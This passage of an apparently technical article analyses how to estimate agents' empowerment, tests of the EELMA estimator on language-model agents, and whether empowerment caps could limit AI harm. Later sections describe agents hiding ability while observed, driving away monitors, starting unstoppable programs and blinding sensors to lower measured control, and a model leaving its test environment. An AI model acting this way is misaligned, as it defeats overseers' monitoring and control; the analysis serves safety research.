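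Most systems are not linear, so researchers approximate them by their response to small actions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* starts from what the system would do if the agent did nothing and measures how a slight push at each moment would change the final state. When there are several agents, each treats the others' actions as noise.

This approximation can underestimate or overestimate the agent's control. A heavy door that opens only under a strong push does not respond to a slight one, so the linear model gives the agent no control over it. If a wall is just beyond where a slight push would take the agent, the linear model lets the agent move through it. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) partly addresses this by measuring small variations around many candidate plans, not only around doing nothing. If one of those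 plans pushes the door hard enough, the calculation can include the control available beyond it.

*C-STEP* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of the noise that the analyst adds, for a system with no noise of its own and a single continuous outcome. In bits,

E ≈ (largest possible entropy of the outcome) − log₂(ε√(2πe))

where ε is the standard deviation of the added noise, which has to be small. The last term is the same in every state, so the choice of ε does not affect which state has the highest empowerment. A limit in bits, however, has no meaning until someone fixes the noise.

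Neural networks can learn the response from data. In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) use networks that describe the result of each action as a Gaussian distribution, and replace the mixture of all the results with a single Gaussian. Each divergence can then be computed with a short formula instead of by sampling. They demonstrated the method only on a simulated pendulum whose dynamics they already knew.

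*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to translate observations and action sequences into new coordinates in which the response to actions is approximately linear, and then applies water-filling. From pairs of 64-by-64-pixel images of a pendulum, the method produced empowerment values close to those computed from the known equations, and an agent that sought high values swung the pendulum up and balanced it. The method also kept a simulated one-legged robot upright with a horizon of 64 steps. Zhao and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, which can be true only to the extent that the translated system is linear with Gaussian noise. The noise is also defined in the learned coordinates, so rescaling them would change the number of bits.

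### Guessing the action from the result

In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) avoid the need for a model of the world. They train a decoder, a neural network that takes the starting and final states and predicts which actions came between them. If the decoder can identify the actions, they must have affected the outcome.

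If q(a | s′, s) is the probability that the decoder gives to the actions the agent really took, then

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log₂ q(a | s′, s)

The two sides are equal if the decoder's probabilities are exactly right, and any error lowers the right-hand side. In the example with equally weighted actions A and B, the correct probability of A after outcome 0 is 2/3, which gives the true mutual information of 0.311 bits. A decoder that sets this probability to 1/2 gives 0.25 bits, and an overconfident one that sets it to 0.9 gives 0.09 bits.

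Training alternates between fitting the decoder to recorded experience and updating a second network to shift probability towards action sequences that the decoder can recognise. Because of this shift, the method gives an open-loop estimate of potential empowerment, not just of the effect of what the agent was already doing. To save time, Mohamed and Rezende also train a network to predict the final value directly. That prediction can be too high or too low, so it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

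In worlds small enough for exact calculation, agents that used these estimates behaved like agents that used the exact values. Zhao and colleagues found that such methods need a lot of data and are often unstable in training. All the methods they compared could keep a ball near the centre of a box, but the 2015 method did not reliably balance a pendulum. When its input was images, it failed to give the upright position a high value.

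Massari and colleagues use a simpler signal. One network predicts the next sensor reading from the current one, and another also sees the agent's action. The agent's reward is how much knowing the action improves the prediction. Under three assumptions about the networks, this reward tracks the mutual information between the actions the agent takes and what follows, which is effective empowerment. In tests on small grid worlds, the agent learned one task faster and another more slowly than an agent rewarded for novelty. These tests measured exploration, so they don't show how accurate the estimate was.

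### Learning skills

A contrastive estimator gives the agent a random code, and the agent follows the corresponding skill. A classifier then uses where the agent ended up to pick its code from a list that also contains codes from other runs. With 1,024 codes on the list, a perfect classifier scores log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so the estimate cannot exceed 10 bits even if the agent has far more control.

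Most skill-learning methods maximise effective empowerment by rewarding skills whose results are easy to tell apart, and they usually start each skill from the same state. This gives a lower bound on that state's potential empowerment, but it does not train the agent to look for a better starting state.

In October 2026, Ji and colleagues wrote in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that they knew of no earlier work that maximised potential empowerment at scale in high-dimensional continuous settings. In the same month, Ji, Lin and colleagues presented a method for doing so in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. In each run, one policy takes the agent to a state, and a randomly chosen skill then starts from there. The skills earn a reward for being recognisable. Their average reward from a state is the estimate of that state's empowerment, and the first policy receives this estimate as its own reward.

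They tested the method in three simulations:

- In Crafter, a survival game with 17 actions, the agent reached 7 or 8 of the 22 achievements in each run. The best earlier result for an agent without external rewards was about 5.5 with the same amount of training. It gathered materials, made tools, fought off zombies and, early in training, built shelters.
- In an arena with a four-legged robot and a ball, the robot went to the ball and stayed near it if only the ball's position counted towards empowerment. Its skills then kicked the ball in different directions. If all 42 variables counted, the robot went to the middle of the arena.
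- A robotic gripper moved behind three blocks, from where its skills could knock them in different directions.

These results supersede the assessment in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, with two qualifications. The method maximises an estimate built from the skills learned so far, and nobody knows the true empowerment in these worlds, so Ji and colleagues judged success by behaviour such as distance from the ball. They also had to choose which variables would count towards empowerment. In Crafter they used only the agent's inventory, because they did not want the agent to gain empowerment by precisely controlling its own hunger or health.

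When all 42 variables counted, one version of the classifier learned to recognise skills from tiny movements, which gave high scores without any useful behaviour. For the continuous worlds, Ji and colleagues therefore used a classifier that compares states from any two moments in a run. Behaviour improved, but the score no longer matches the definition of empowerment exactly, so it is not a strict lower bound on it.

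### What an estimate from below can show

The approximations differ in what they estimate and in how they can be wrong.

| Method | Kind of empowerment | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Blahut–Arimoto with a correct model | Potential | None beyond the gap between its bounds |
| Sampling with a learned model (Jung and colleagues) | Potential | Too high or too low |
| Linear response with Gaussian noise (Salge and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues) | Potential | Too high or too low |
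| Decoder (Mohamed and Rezende) | Potential | Too low, before the final prediction step |
| Skill learning from a fixed start | Effective | Too low |
| Skills plus a policy that seeks good starting states (Ji and colleagues) | Potential | Mostly too low |

A lower bound on empowerment can show that an agent exceeds a limit, but not that it stays within one. Suppose a rule limits an agent's empowerment to 5 bits. A valid lower bound of 7 bits proves that the agent exceeds the limit. With a lower bound of 3 bits, the agent may still exceed it, because its true empowerment could be much higher than 3 bits.

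The experiments in *Scaling Empowered Agents* show how much a weak estimator can miss. Ji and colleagues also ran the methods of Mohamed and Rezende and of Zhao and colleagues with the four-legged robot. When all the variables were counted, the agents trained by these methods barely moved, while the newer method, with the same robot in the same world, found skills that spread across the whole arena. Someone who had only the older methods might have concluded that the robot had little control over its surroundings.

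### Upper bounds

An upper bound starts from a reference distribution q over outcomes, which can be any distribution at all. For any way of choosing actions,

I(A; S′ | s) = Σ p(a) D(p(S′ | a, s) ‖ q) − D(p(S′ | s) ‖ q)

where p(S′ | s) is the true mixture of outcomes. A KL divergence is never negative, so leaving out the last term can only increase the right-hand side. What remains is an average over actions, which cannot exceed its largest term. Therefore

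E(s) ≤ max over a of D(p(S′ | a, s) ‖ q)

The upper bound in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is this formula with the current mixture as q. Any q gives a valid upper bound, though a poor choice makes it loose. For actions A and B, assigning probability 0.5 to each outcome gives a bound of 1 bit, while probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give the exact value, 0.322 bits. An inspector could therefore let a system's developer propose q and would only have to check the maximum.

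The maximum is hard to check because it covers every action sequence. Suppose the agent has a third action, C, which always produces an outcome that A and B never produce. Its true empowerment is then log₂(9/4) = 1.17 bits, so a certificate of 0.322 bits based on A and B is false. Averaging the divergences over the actions that an agent usually takes does not bound its empowerment from above either. Karl and colleagues' single Gaussian is an example of a reference distribution q, but they average the divergences over one policy. With accurate dynamics, this gives an upper bound on the effective empowerment of that policy, not on the agent's true empowerment.

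The bound also requires a model that is correct for every sequence, including untried ones. A model learned from records of an agent's behaviour may be accurate for familiar actions but wrong for others.

With a trusted model, we can sometimes bound empowerment from above without checking each sequence. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the outcome, which is at most the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. On the open grid, where there are ten million ten-step sequences, an agent that slips can still reach no more than 221 cells, so its empowerment is at most 7.79 bits.

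No such shortcut works for every world. For example, a lamp might light only if the switches on a panel satisfy a long list of logical conditions, which the "all off" setting doesn't. Someone who controls the switches has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp if any setting lights it, and 0 bits if none does. Finding out which is the case is the satisfiability problem, a standard problem in computer science that no known method solves quickly in every case. It is hard even for someone who knows exactly how the panel works.

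### What samples can rule out

Without a trusted model, an inspector has to rely on trials. Suppose a keypad accepts a million codes, and one of them opens a control panel with 1,024 settings. An agent that can enter one code and then choose one setting has about 10 bits of empowerment. If the inspector tries 10,000 codes at random, there is a 99% chance that none of them opens the panel. The records would then be the same as for a keypad connected to nothing, where the agent has 0 bits.

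McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a general version of the fact behind this example. If an event has a probability of at most 1/N, then N random trials miss it at least a quarter of the time. For large N and a probability of exactly 1/N, they miss it about 37% of the time. Such events are especially important for potential empowerment because it depends on the best way of choosing actions, which can give half of the weight to an action that random testing would almost never try.

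Their main theorem concerns lower bounds. Consider any method that takes N samples and reports a number of natural-log units that is below the true mutual information at least 99% of the time, whatever the underlying distribution. If N is at least 50, then with a probability of at least 96% the method reports no more than

2 ln N + 5

This is 27 bits for a thousand samples and 47 bits for a million. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that the number of samples has to grow exponentially with the information.

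To see why, suppose a thousand trials all give different results. The results might come from a billion possibilities, which is about 30 bits, or from 10³⁰, which is about 100 bits. A thousand draws would almost certainly contain no repeats in either case, so we cannot tell from the data which it is. A method that must not overestimate in either case therefore cannot report more than about 30 bits.

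The program with a 50-key keyboard has about 113 bits of empowerment over twenty keystrokes. By the theorem, a method that assumes nothing about the keyboard would need about 8 quadrillion samples to report a lower bound that high. An inspector who knows that each key adds its own character to the file could reach the same figure after testing the fifty keys. The theorem applies only to methods that make no such assumptions, so a large estimate from far fewer samples depends on them.

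McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof that MINE, a popular neural-network estimator, needs far fewer samples. They suggest instead estimating two entropies and subtracting one from the other. In their experiments, this was more accurate for large amounts of information. But each entropy estimate tends to be too high, so the difference can be too high or too low and is not a bound.

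One upper bound can be estimated from samples. An inspector can take a forecast q and average log₂(1/q(s′)) over an agent's recorded outcomes s′. With enough independent samples, and a forecast that gives no outcome a tiny probability, this average is close to or above the entropy of the outcomes, which is at least as large as the mutual information. If the agent is recorded ending up in each of eight rooms equally often, its effective empowerment over the choice of room is at most about 3 bits.

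That result covers only the recorded behaviour. The agent might be able to enter a hundred other rooms but have no reason to, or it might avoid them while being observed. Any estimate based on behaviour has this weakness, including Song and colleagues' estimate for agents built on language models. Training the agent to show as much control as it can will raise the lower bound, but a failed attempt does not prove that the agent lacks the ability.

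### What certification would require

To certify that an agent's empowerment is below a limit, an inspector needs a fixed description of the world, a complete list of the agent's possible actions, and a model that is reliable for every sequence of them. The inspector must then find a reference distribution q and prove that no sequence produces an outcome distribution whose divergence from q exceeds the limit. This is possible for a small machine with known mechanics, but no such model exists for a program with access to the internet.

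A narrow interface makes certification much easier. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a ceiling that requires neither a model nor samples:

E ≤ T log₂ |𝒜|

where T is the number of steps and |𝒜| is the number of actions available at each step. The ceiling holds even if the agent can react to what it observes, and even if the capacity counts its influence on the whole course of events. It is often far too high, as on the open grid. But if a system can only send one of four fixed replies each day, its empowerment over a week is at most 14 bits, however capable it is and whatever happens to its replies.

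The list of actions must include everything about the system that can affect the world. If the system can also choose the minute when it sends its reply, it has 4 × 1,440 = 5,760 possible actions a day, and the upper bound for one day rises from 2 bits to 12.5.

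## Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

An agent built on a language model observes and acts only through text, such as web pages, commands and error messages. The same web page rarely appears twice in identical form, so empowerment can't be estimated by counting how often each action leads to each outcome. The main attempt to estimate it in this setting is EELMA, which Song and colleagues presented at ICML 2026. The project began at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. According to the project's web page, MATS's *EELMA* (2025), the motive was a lack of empirical methods for measuring power in such agents.

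### From text to bits

EELMA works from logs of an agent's behaviour. Each example consists of an observation s, the action a that the agent took next, and an observation s* from the same run after a random delay. An embedding model converts each of the three into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A small trainable network then reduces each list to 32 numbers.

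Two scores are trained to pick out the true later observation from a batch that also contains observations from other runs. One score uses only the current observation, while the other also uses the action. With enough training and data, they approach

score with the action ≈ log₂ [P(s* | s, a) / P(s*)]

score without it ≈ log₂ [P(s* | s) / P(s*)]

Subtracting the second from the first gives log₂ [P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s)], which measures how much the action changed the probability of what followed. Averaging this value over the logged data estimates the mutual information between actions and later observations.

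Suppose an administrator's panel makes up one in eight of the later pages in a log. From the login page, the agent types the right password half the time and then always reaches the panel. When it types the right password, the score is log₂ 8 = 3 bits with the action and log₂ 4 = 2 bits without it, so the action adds 1 bit.

Now suppose the agent never mistypes the password. Both scores are 3 bits and the difference is zero, because it was already certain before the agent typed anything that the panel would follow. The agent could still type a wrong password, so its potential empowerment over the panel is 1 bit in both cases. EELMA averages over the actions the agent took and doesn't search for the most informative mix of actions, so it estimates effective empowerment.

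An agent whose actions never vary on one task may act differently on others. For the web experiments, Song and colleagues added randomly generated goals to get more diverse behaviour. EELMA needs no reward or list of goals, but its result depends on which tasks the testers assign.

### Checking the estimates in small games

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA in two games with few enough states to calculate effective empowerment by counting. The agent moved around a five-by-five grid with boxes in one game, and moved four disks between three rods in the other, the Tower of Hanoi. EELMA's estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the counted values. In the grid, the estimates were low where fixed boxes confined the agent to two squares and higher where it could push the boxes.

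EELMA's estimated levels were less accurate than its rankings. Its average was 0.149 bits on the grid, where the counted average was 0.134, and 0.223 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, where the counted average was 0.295. An EELMA estimate can be too high or too low because it is the difference between two contrastive scores. Each score can provide a lower bound on information, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound.

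Song and colleagues had a small language model reword every observation to imitate the variability of ordinary language. Counting then failed because it treated two descriptions of the same position as different states.

| Average effective empowerment | Grid | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, original text | 0.134 bits | 0.295 bits |
| Counting, reworded text | 0.011 bits | 0.082 bits |
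| EELMA, original text | 0.149 bits | 0.223 bits |
| EELMA, reworded text | 0.155 bits | 0.025 bits |

EELMA handled rewording on the grid but not in the Tower of Hanoi. The paper reports a typical error of only 0.127 bits per state for the reworded Tower of Hanoi, which is hard to reconcile with an average estimate that is 0.27 bits too low. Poor rewording may explain some of the error. In one example, disks 4, 3, 2 and 1 became "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first". Song and colleagues conclude that EELMA is only partly robust to paraphrase.

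The result also depends on how the embedding model is trained. On the reworded grid, the typical error with an unmodified embedding model was 0.107 bits, nearly as large as the average being measured. Light retraining halved the error, but heavier retraining made the method fail.

### The same game with a different agent

The games also show how much effective empowerment depends on the agent's competence. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, the estimate fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent remember three previous steps instead of none raised the estimate in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Potential empowerment did not change, because the rules and available moves stayed the same.

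Across these variations, agents with higher empowerment estimates tended to earn more reward. Song and colleagues cite a theorem in which guaranteed reward grows with the square root of empowerment. It assumes that rewards are spread at random over all states, that the agent can reach every state, and that it chooses better actions more often according to a particular rule. The theorem's "reward" also includes a bonus for unpredictable actions, so the theorem does not guarantee success at the task itself.

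### Web browsing and customer service

Song and colleagues compared EELMA's estimates with discounted reward on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites. Discounted reward gives less credit for a success that takes more steps. The two measures had a correlation of between 0.83 and 0.94 in three domains: GitLab (a site for sharing code), Reddit, and the panel for administering an online shop. They showed no relationship in the fourth domain, shopping as a customer. Song and colleagues suggest that reasoning about prices, rather than control of the website, may have limited performance there.

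Each of these correlations rests on only three models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3, all from OpenAI. With three points, two unrelated quantities would often show a correlation this strong in one direction or the other, roughly 22% to 37% of the time. The results for Reddit, where the correlation was 0.86, show what such a figure can hide:

| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Estimated empowerment |
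|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 106 | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| o3 | 18 of 105 | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 of 106 | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |

GPT-4o had the highest reward and the highest estimated empowerment, which accounts for most of the correlation between the two. But o3 completed the most tasks and had the lowest estimated empowerment, slightly below that of a model that completed fewer than a third as many.

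Song and colleagues also pooled the four domains and added a fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B. They did the same for τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests for an airline and a retailer by calling software tools. There they tested three sizes of Qwen2.5. They compared EELMA with simpler statistics from the same logs:

| Rank correlation with reward | WebArena (16 pairs) | τ-bench (6 pairs) |
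|---|---|---|
| EELMA | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Variety of states visited (entropy) | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| Variety of actions (entropy) | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| Share of states covered | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Length of run | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Share of states in a run that are unique | −0.38 | 0.60 |

Each pair is one model in one domain. EELMA did better than the alternatives on both benchmarks, which suggests that it captures something beyond how much an agent moves around. But unrelated quantities would show correlations as strong as EELMA's about one time in seven, even if all the pairs were independent. The evidence that EELMA tracks performance is much stronger in the games than in realistic software.

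### High scores without success

On the Reddit tasks, Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment in 43 of 106 runs, more than twice the rate of any other model. When it left, it most often went to the real Reddit website, which it apparently confused with the test copy. The model scored high on empowerment while failing its tasks.

The high score is plainly an error if EELMA is used to measure performance. It is more defensible for EELMA's other proposed use, measuring influence, because an agent that can reach the public internet has more possible futures than one confined to a copy of a website. The score is also helpful to an overseer, who would want to know that an agent had left the test environment, even by mistake.

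The retail half of τ-bench has no such defence. All the models did badly there, and the smaller ones invented a variety of invalid tool calls, which gave them higher empowerment estimates than better models. This is probably because different invalid calls produce different text in the log, so EELMA can distinguish their results even though none of them helps a customer. If so, the error messages are like the switches on the toggle board, which the person could control but didn't care about.

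Testers could limit which variables count towards empowerment, as Ji and colleagues did in their simulations. For a web agent, that might mean comparing account permissions or changed files instead of whole pages. Varied error messages would then no longer raise measured empowerment, but testers would have to decide in advance which kinds of change matter.

### The login experiment

The most direct test of EELMA as a safety monitor used a version of the shop's administration panel that did not log the agent in automatically. The agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them before it could do its task. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step succeeded in logging in on 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its runs, and GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20.

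Averaged by run, typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits and typing invalid ones scored −0.094 bits. Nobody had labeled logins as important for EELMA, and entering the credentials earned no reward. This is good evidence that the method can identify a moment when an agent gains access.

The averages over individual entries give more detail:

| Text entered | Number of entries | Average score |
|---|---|---|
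| Valid username | 458 | 0.448 bits |
| Invalid username | 22 | 0.170 bits |
| Valid password | 244 | 0.210 bits |
| Invalid password | 265 | −0.152 bits |

The valid username scored twice as high as the valid password, even though the password completes the login. The subtraction may explain this. Once the agent has entered a valid username, a successful login may already be likely, so the valid password changes the forecast less. The difference between valid and invalid usernames was not statistically significant, partly because there were few invalid ones.

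True mutual information is never negative, but the score for a single outcome can be. Suppose the agent reaches the panel half the time overall, but only 20% of the time after a wrong password, when it has to try again. After a wrong password, reaching the panel scores log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.32 bits, and not reaching it scores log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits. The average is 0.2 × (−1.32) + 0.8 × 0.68 = 0.28 bits, which is positive because a wrong password also changes what is likely to happen next.

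With correct probabilities and enough data, invalid passwords would have an average score of at least zero. Song and colleagues attribute the negative values to limited data and errors in the approximation. The average of −0.152 bits implies an error nearly as large as the 0.210 bits for a valid password. The gap between valid and invalid entries is more reliable than either number, because an error that affects both equally cancels out.

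However, the definition does not guarantee the gap. If an agent had only one attempt at a password and a 50% chance of typing it correctly, an exact calculation would give success and failure 1 bit each. A high score means that an action changed what was likely to follow, which could include losing access.

### Newer agents and other methods

The models in these experiments are far weaker than those of late 2026. In the main WebArena runs, they completed 5% to 17% of tasks in each domain. Results from agents that usually fail may not carry over to agents that usually succeed, especially since a reliable agent leaves less variation for EELMA to measure. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of EELMA on newer agents. Ji and colleagues did not test their later estimator on language-model agents.

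*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a different calculation to people who write with an AI assistant. A person's next action cannot carry more information about the future than the entropy of that action, which a language model can estimate from how predictable the action is. Applied to an AI agent, the same calculation would give an upper estimate of effective empowerment for one action, which EELMA does not provide. This estimate could be far above the true value. An agent equally likely to choose any of eight wordings of the same search would have 3 bits of entropy, even if all eight returned the same results.

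Tests of power-seeking in newer models have mostly judged behaviour directly. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) put frontier models in charge of a simulated Linux system and used a language model to look for five kinds of behaviour, including acquiring resources and concealing actions. After correction against human judgements, the estimated rate of power-seeking was between 0 and about 5% for each model. When models were explicitly prompted to seek power, the test detected it every time. This approach measures what a model tends to do rather than how much control it has, and it can find only the kinds of behaviour defined in advance.

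### Using the estimate as a monitor

EELMA could complement such tests by showing a reviewer where in a long log the agent's actions most changed what followed. The reviewer would still have to judge whether those actions were legitimate. In the login experiment, for example, the agent needed access to do its assigned work, and the published instructions for the web agents include the address of the page with the passwords. Song and colleagues say that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent is seeking power.

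An alarm based on EELMA would also miss some gains in power. EELMA learns from examples what follows a login, and the experiment supplied 137 successful logins. An agent that broke into an unfamiliar system once would supply only one example. Song and colleagues leave out indirect power, such as influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. If an agent persuaded an employee to grant it access the following week, a log that ended on the day of their conversation would not include the effect.

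Song and colleagues suggest using EELMA as a training objective in future work. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training on their own log-based measure, because rewarding a system for its score corrupts the measurement. The invalid tool calls show one way this could happen, since an agent could raise its score by producing more varied errors.

The estimates are even less suitable for setting an absolute limit. All three OpenAI models scored lower when using the shop's administration panel than when shopping as ordinary customers. A limit of 0.5 bits would have stopped GPT-4o from shopping, where its estimate was 0.69 bits, but allowed it to administer the shop, where its estimate was 0.46 bits.

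## What a cap on empowerment would and would not limit

Suppose overseers could calculate any AI system's empowerment exactly, with none of the errors in EELMA's estimates. They might then forbid systems from exceeding a certain number of bits. The case for such a cap rests on four premises:

1. An agent needs control over outcomes to cause large harm.
2. Empowerment measures that control.
3. Overseers can limit empowerment without knowing the agent's goals.
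4. An agent under the limit can still be useful.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* considered penalising empowerment in 2016 and illustrated the appeal with a cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. The robot's designers might want to prevent this even if the robot never uses the water there. In a 2017 online discussion of the proposal, one commenter objected that it would stop agents from doing their jobs, because an agent needs large effects on whatever its task concerns. The commenter suggested minimising empowerment over most, but not all, aspects of the future.

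### Penalties, caps and limits on gains

A designer could restrict an agent's empowerment with a penalty, a hard cap or a limit on gains. A penalty reduces the agent's reward for each bit of empowerment. A hard cap rules out any state in which the agent has more than a fixed number of bits. A limit on gains restricts how far the agent's empowerment can rise above a baseline, such as what it would have if it did nothing.

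Suppose a robot has 3 bits of empowerment in its workshop and can earn a reward of 8 by working there. If it first fetches a master key, its empowerment rises to 5 bits and its reward to 10. With a penalty of 0.5 per bit of empowerment, it scores 7.5 with the key and 6.5 without it, so it fetches the key. With a penalty of 2 per bit, it scores 0 with the key and 2 without it, so it leaves the key alone. A cap of 4 bits rules out fetching the key whatever the reward, and so does a limit of 1 bit on gains in empowerment. But if the robot started with 6 bits in a larger workshop, the cap would forbid it from being there, while the limit on gains would still let it work.

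A penalty therefore doesn't limit an agent if the reward is large enough to outweigh it. For penalties on an AI's impact in general, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, address this problem by bounding the task reward at a level the AI can approach without much difficulty and leaving the penalty unbounded. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes hard caps as policy. It recommends maximum "agency levels" for AI systems, comparable to emission standards, with a mandatory stop when a system reaches the limit.

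The effect of a cap also depends on whether it covers effective or potential empowerment. An agent that cuts a city's power every day at noon has no effective empowerment, because its action never varies, so a cap on effective empowerment would permit any harm that an agent causes predictably. Potential empowerment includes what the agent could have done instead, but it is a property of the agent's situation, so capping it mostly means restricting keys, accounts, motors and network connections. If the calculation also counts what an agent could do with passwords it doesn't know, almost any program with a keyboard and an internet connection would exceed a low cap.

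### One bit and a million homes

*Concrete Problems* describes an agent whose only choice is whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million homes. It has two possible actions, so its empowerment is at most 1 bit. A chatbot that writes a 1,000-token answer, where each token is a word or part of a word from a vocabulary of 50,000, can have about 15,600 bits of empowerment over the text on a screen. A cap between those figures would stop the chatbot but allow the agent that can cut the power.

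A switch that cuts power to a million homes gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because all the homes lose power together, leaving only two possible outcomes. If the agent had a separate switch for each home, it would have a million bits, but the worst it could do would still be to cut power to all of them.

Empowerment can also be very high when an agent has hardly any effect. *Concrete Problems* points out that if someone in the environment writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment is as high as it can be. On the open grid, for example, an agent has 7.79 bits of empowerment over ten steps. If an observer writes down every move, each sequence of moves leaves a different record, and empowerment rises to 23.2 bits. The notes play the same role as the switches on the toggle board. Overseers could leave the notes out of the description of the world, but they would first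 have to decide that the notes don't matter, and they would be wrong if someone later acted on them.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) objects to penalising empowerment because it is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". Adding duplicate actions doesn't change empowerment, but changing what counts as a single action does, as the comparison of keystrokes with week-long plans showed.

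The second premise is therefore false if it means that more bits allow more harm. The first premise is more plausible. If one of an agent's options leads to a disaster and another prevents it, the agent has some control over the outcome, so its empowerment is above zero when the description includes the disaster. A cap close to zero should then limit even the power switch.

### What a small cap guarantees

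The guarantee below shows how much a small cap limits. We derived it from two established results, and it is not a published theorem about AI systems.

By the theorem that describes empowerment as the radius of the reachable futures, which Ji and colleagues proved, a cap of C bits means that some forecast q lies within C bits of every outcome distribution the agent can produce. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this divergence into a difference in probabilities. If D(p ‖ q) is at most C bits, then no event can differ in probability between p and q by more than √(C ln 2 / 2). The results of any two actions are each within this distance of q, so they can be at most twice as far from each other:

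difference between any two actions ≤ √(2C ln 2)

The same limit applies to the expected value of any outcome measure scaled from 0 to 1, such as the share of homes without power. The best argument for a cap is that nobody has to list the possible harms in advance, because the formula covers every measure of the described outcomes.

At C = 0.01, the limit is 0.12, so the agent's choice could change the expected number of homes without power by at most about 118,000 out of a million. At 1 bit, the formula gives 1.18, which sets no useful limit because a measure scaled from 0 to 1 can't change by more than 1 anyway. With the power switch, an agent with 1 bit can cause the largest possible change.

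A stronger guarantee is available if one of the agent's options, such as doing nothing, makes a particular harm impossible. If another option causes that harm with probability p, the agent's empowerment is at least

log₂(1 + p(1 − p)^((1 − p)/p))

For small p, this is about 0.53p. A cap of 0.01 bits then keeps the probability of the harm below 2%.

| Cap | Largest difference in expected value between two actions | Highest probability of a harm that another option rules out |
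|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | no limit | no limit |
| 0.5 bits | 0.83 | 70% |
| 0.1 bits | 0.37 | 18% |
| 0.01 bits | 0.12 | 1.9% |
| 0.001 bits | 0.04 | 0.19% |

A cap on empowerment must be extremely low to guard against severe harms. If the agent could rule out a disaster by doing nothing, keeping the disaster's probability below one in a million requires a cap of about 0.0000005 bits. Without an option that rules it out, the general formula requires a cap nearly a million times lower.

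The guarantee covers only the variables in the description, so a cap on a robot's control over boxes doesn't limit what the robot does to people. It also covers only effects within the stated horizon, so an agent could still light a fuse that burns past the horizon. If the calculation assumes that the agent fixes its actions in advance, the guarantee doesn't cover what the agent could do by reacting to events.

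Finally, the guarantee covers only differences between the outcomes of the agent's options. If a disaster will happen whatever the agent does, the agent has zero empowerment over it and satisfies any cap, even if it caused the disaster a minute earlier. Armstrong and Levinstein instead compare against a world in which nobody successfully turned the AI on. Adding "never turned on" to the options in the calculation would extend the guarantee to harm caused by the system's presence, but would require predicting what would have happened without the system.

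### Useful work needs bits too

The small-cap formula applies to every outcome measure, including whether a customer gets what they asked for. An assistant that can reliably deliver any of N different outcomes on request needs at least log₂ N bits of empowerment. To retrieve any one of 1,024 documents, it needs at least 10 bits. If it may fetch the wrong document one time in ten, it still needs about 8.5 bits, by Fano's inequality. A cap that allowed 10 bits would also allow an agent to control ten separate power switches.

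A cap of 0.01 bits would make an assistant almost useless. If a person were equally likely to need a yes or a no, the assistant could give the right answer at most 55.9% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Some useful machines need no empowerment. A press that stamps the same part all day has only one action, and its owner decides when to turn it on. But people want AI agents mainly because they can respond to many kinds of requests. For such agents, the fourth premise is false if a single cap covers everything they affect and is low enough to guarantee much.

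### Lowering the number without reducing the harm

Limiting empowerment can also reward an agent for lowering it in harmful ways. *Concrete Problems* gives the example of a vase. An agent that can either break the vase or leave it alone has 1 bit of empowerment over it, and none once it is broken. If empowerment is penalized at every step, the agent can reduce its total penalty by smashing the vase immediately. A hard cap creates this incentive only if the extra bit would put the agent over the limit. A limit on gains in empowerment doesn't reward the agent for losing options, but it also gives the agent no reason to protect the vase.

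More worryingly, a penalty on empowerment could reward an AI system for avoiding people who monitor it, or anyone else who responds to what it does. On the open grid, for example, an agent would lower its empowerment from 23.2 bits to 7.79 by making the observer with the notebook leave.

An agent could also give up control after setting events in motion. Suppose it can start a second program that nobody can stop. Before it starts the program, it has 1 bit of empowerment over whether the program runs. Afterwards it has none, although the program may go on to do enormous damage. A penalty on empowerment at every step would therefore favour starting the program early.

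Adding noise also lowers empowerment. If the power switch worked only half the time, the agent's empowerment would fall from 1 bit to 0.32, but pressing the switch would still cut power to 500,000 homes on average. If the calculation used the agent's own sensors, the agent could also lower its measured empowerment by blinding itself, as with the disconnected box sensor described earlier.

These incentives follow from the formula, but a real system would act on them only if it optimised the penalty well enough to find them. Measuring empowerment against an overseer's fixed description of the world would remove an agent's incentive to blind itself, but it would not protect the vase or the observer, because breaking the vase and driving the observer away really do reduce the agent's control.

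### Many small influences

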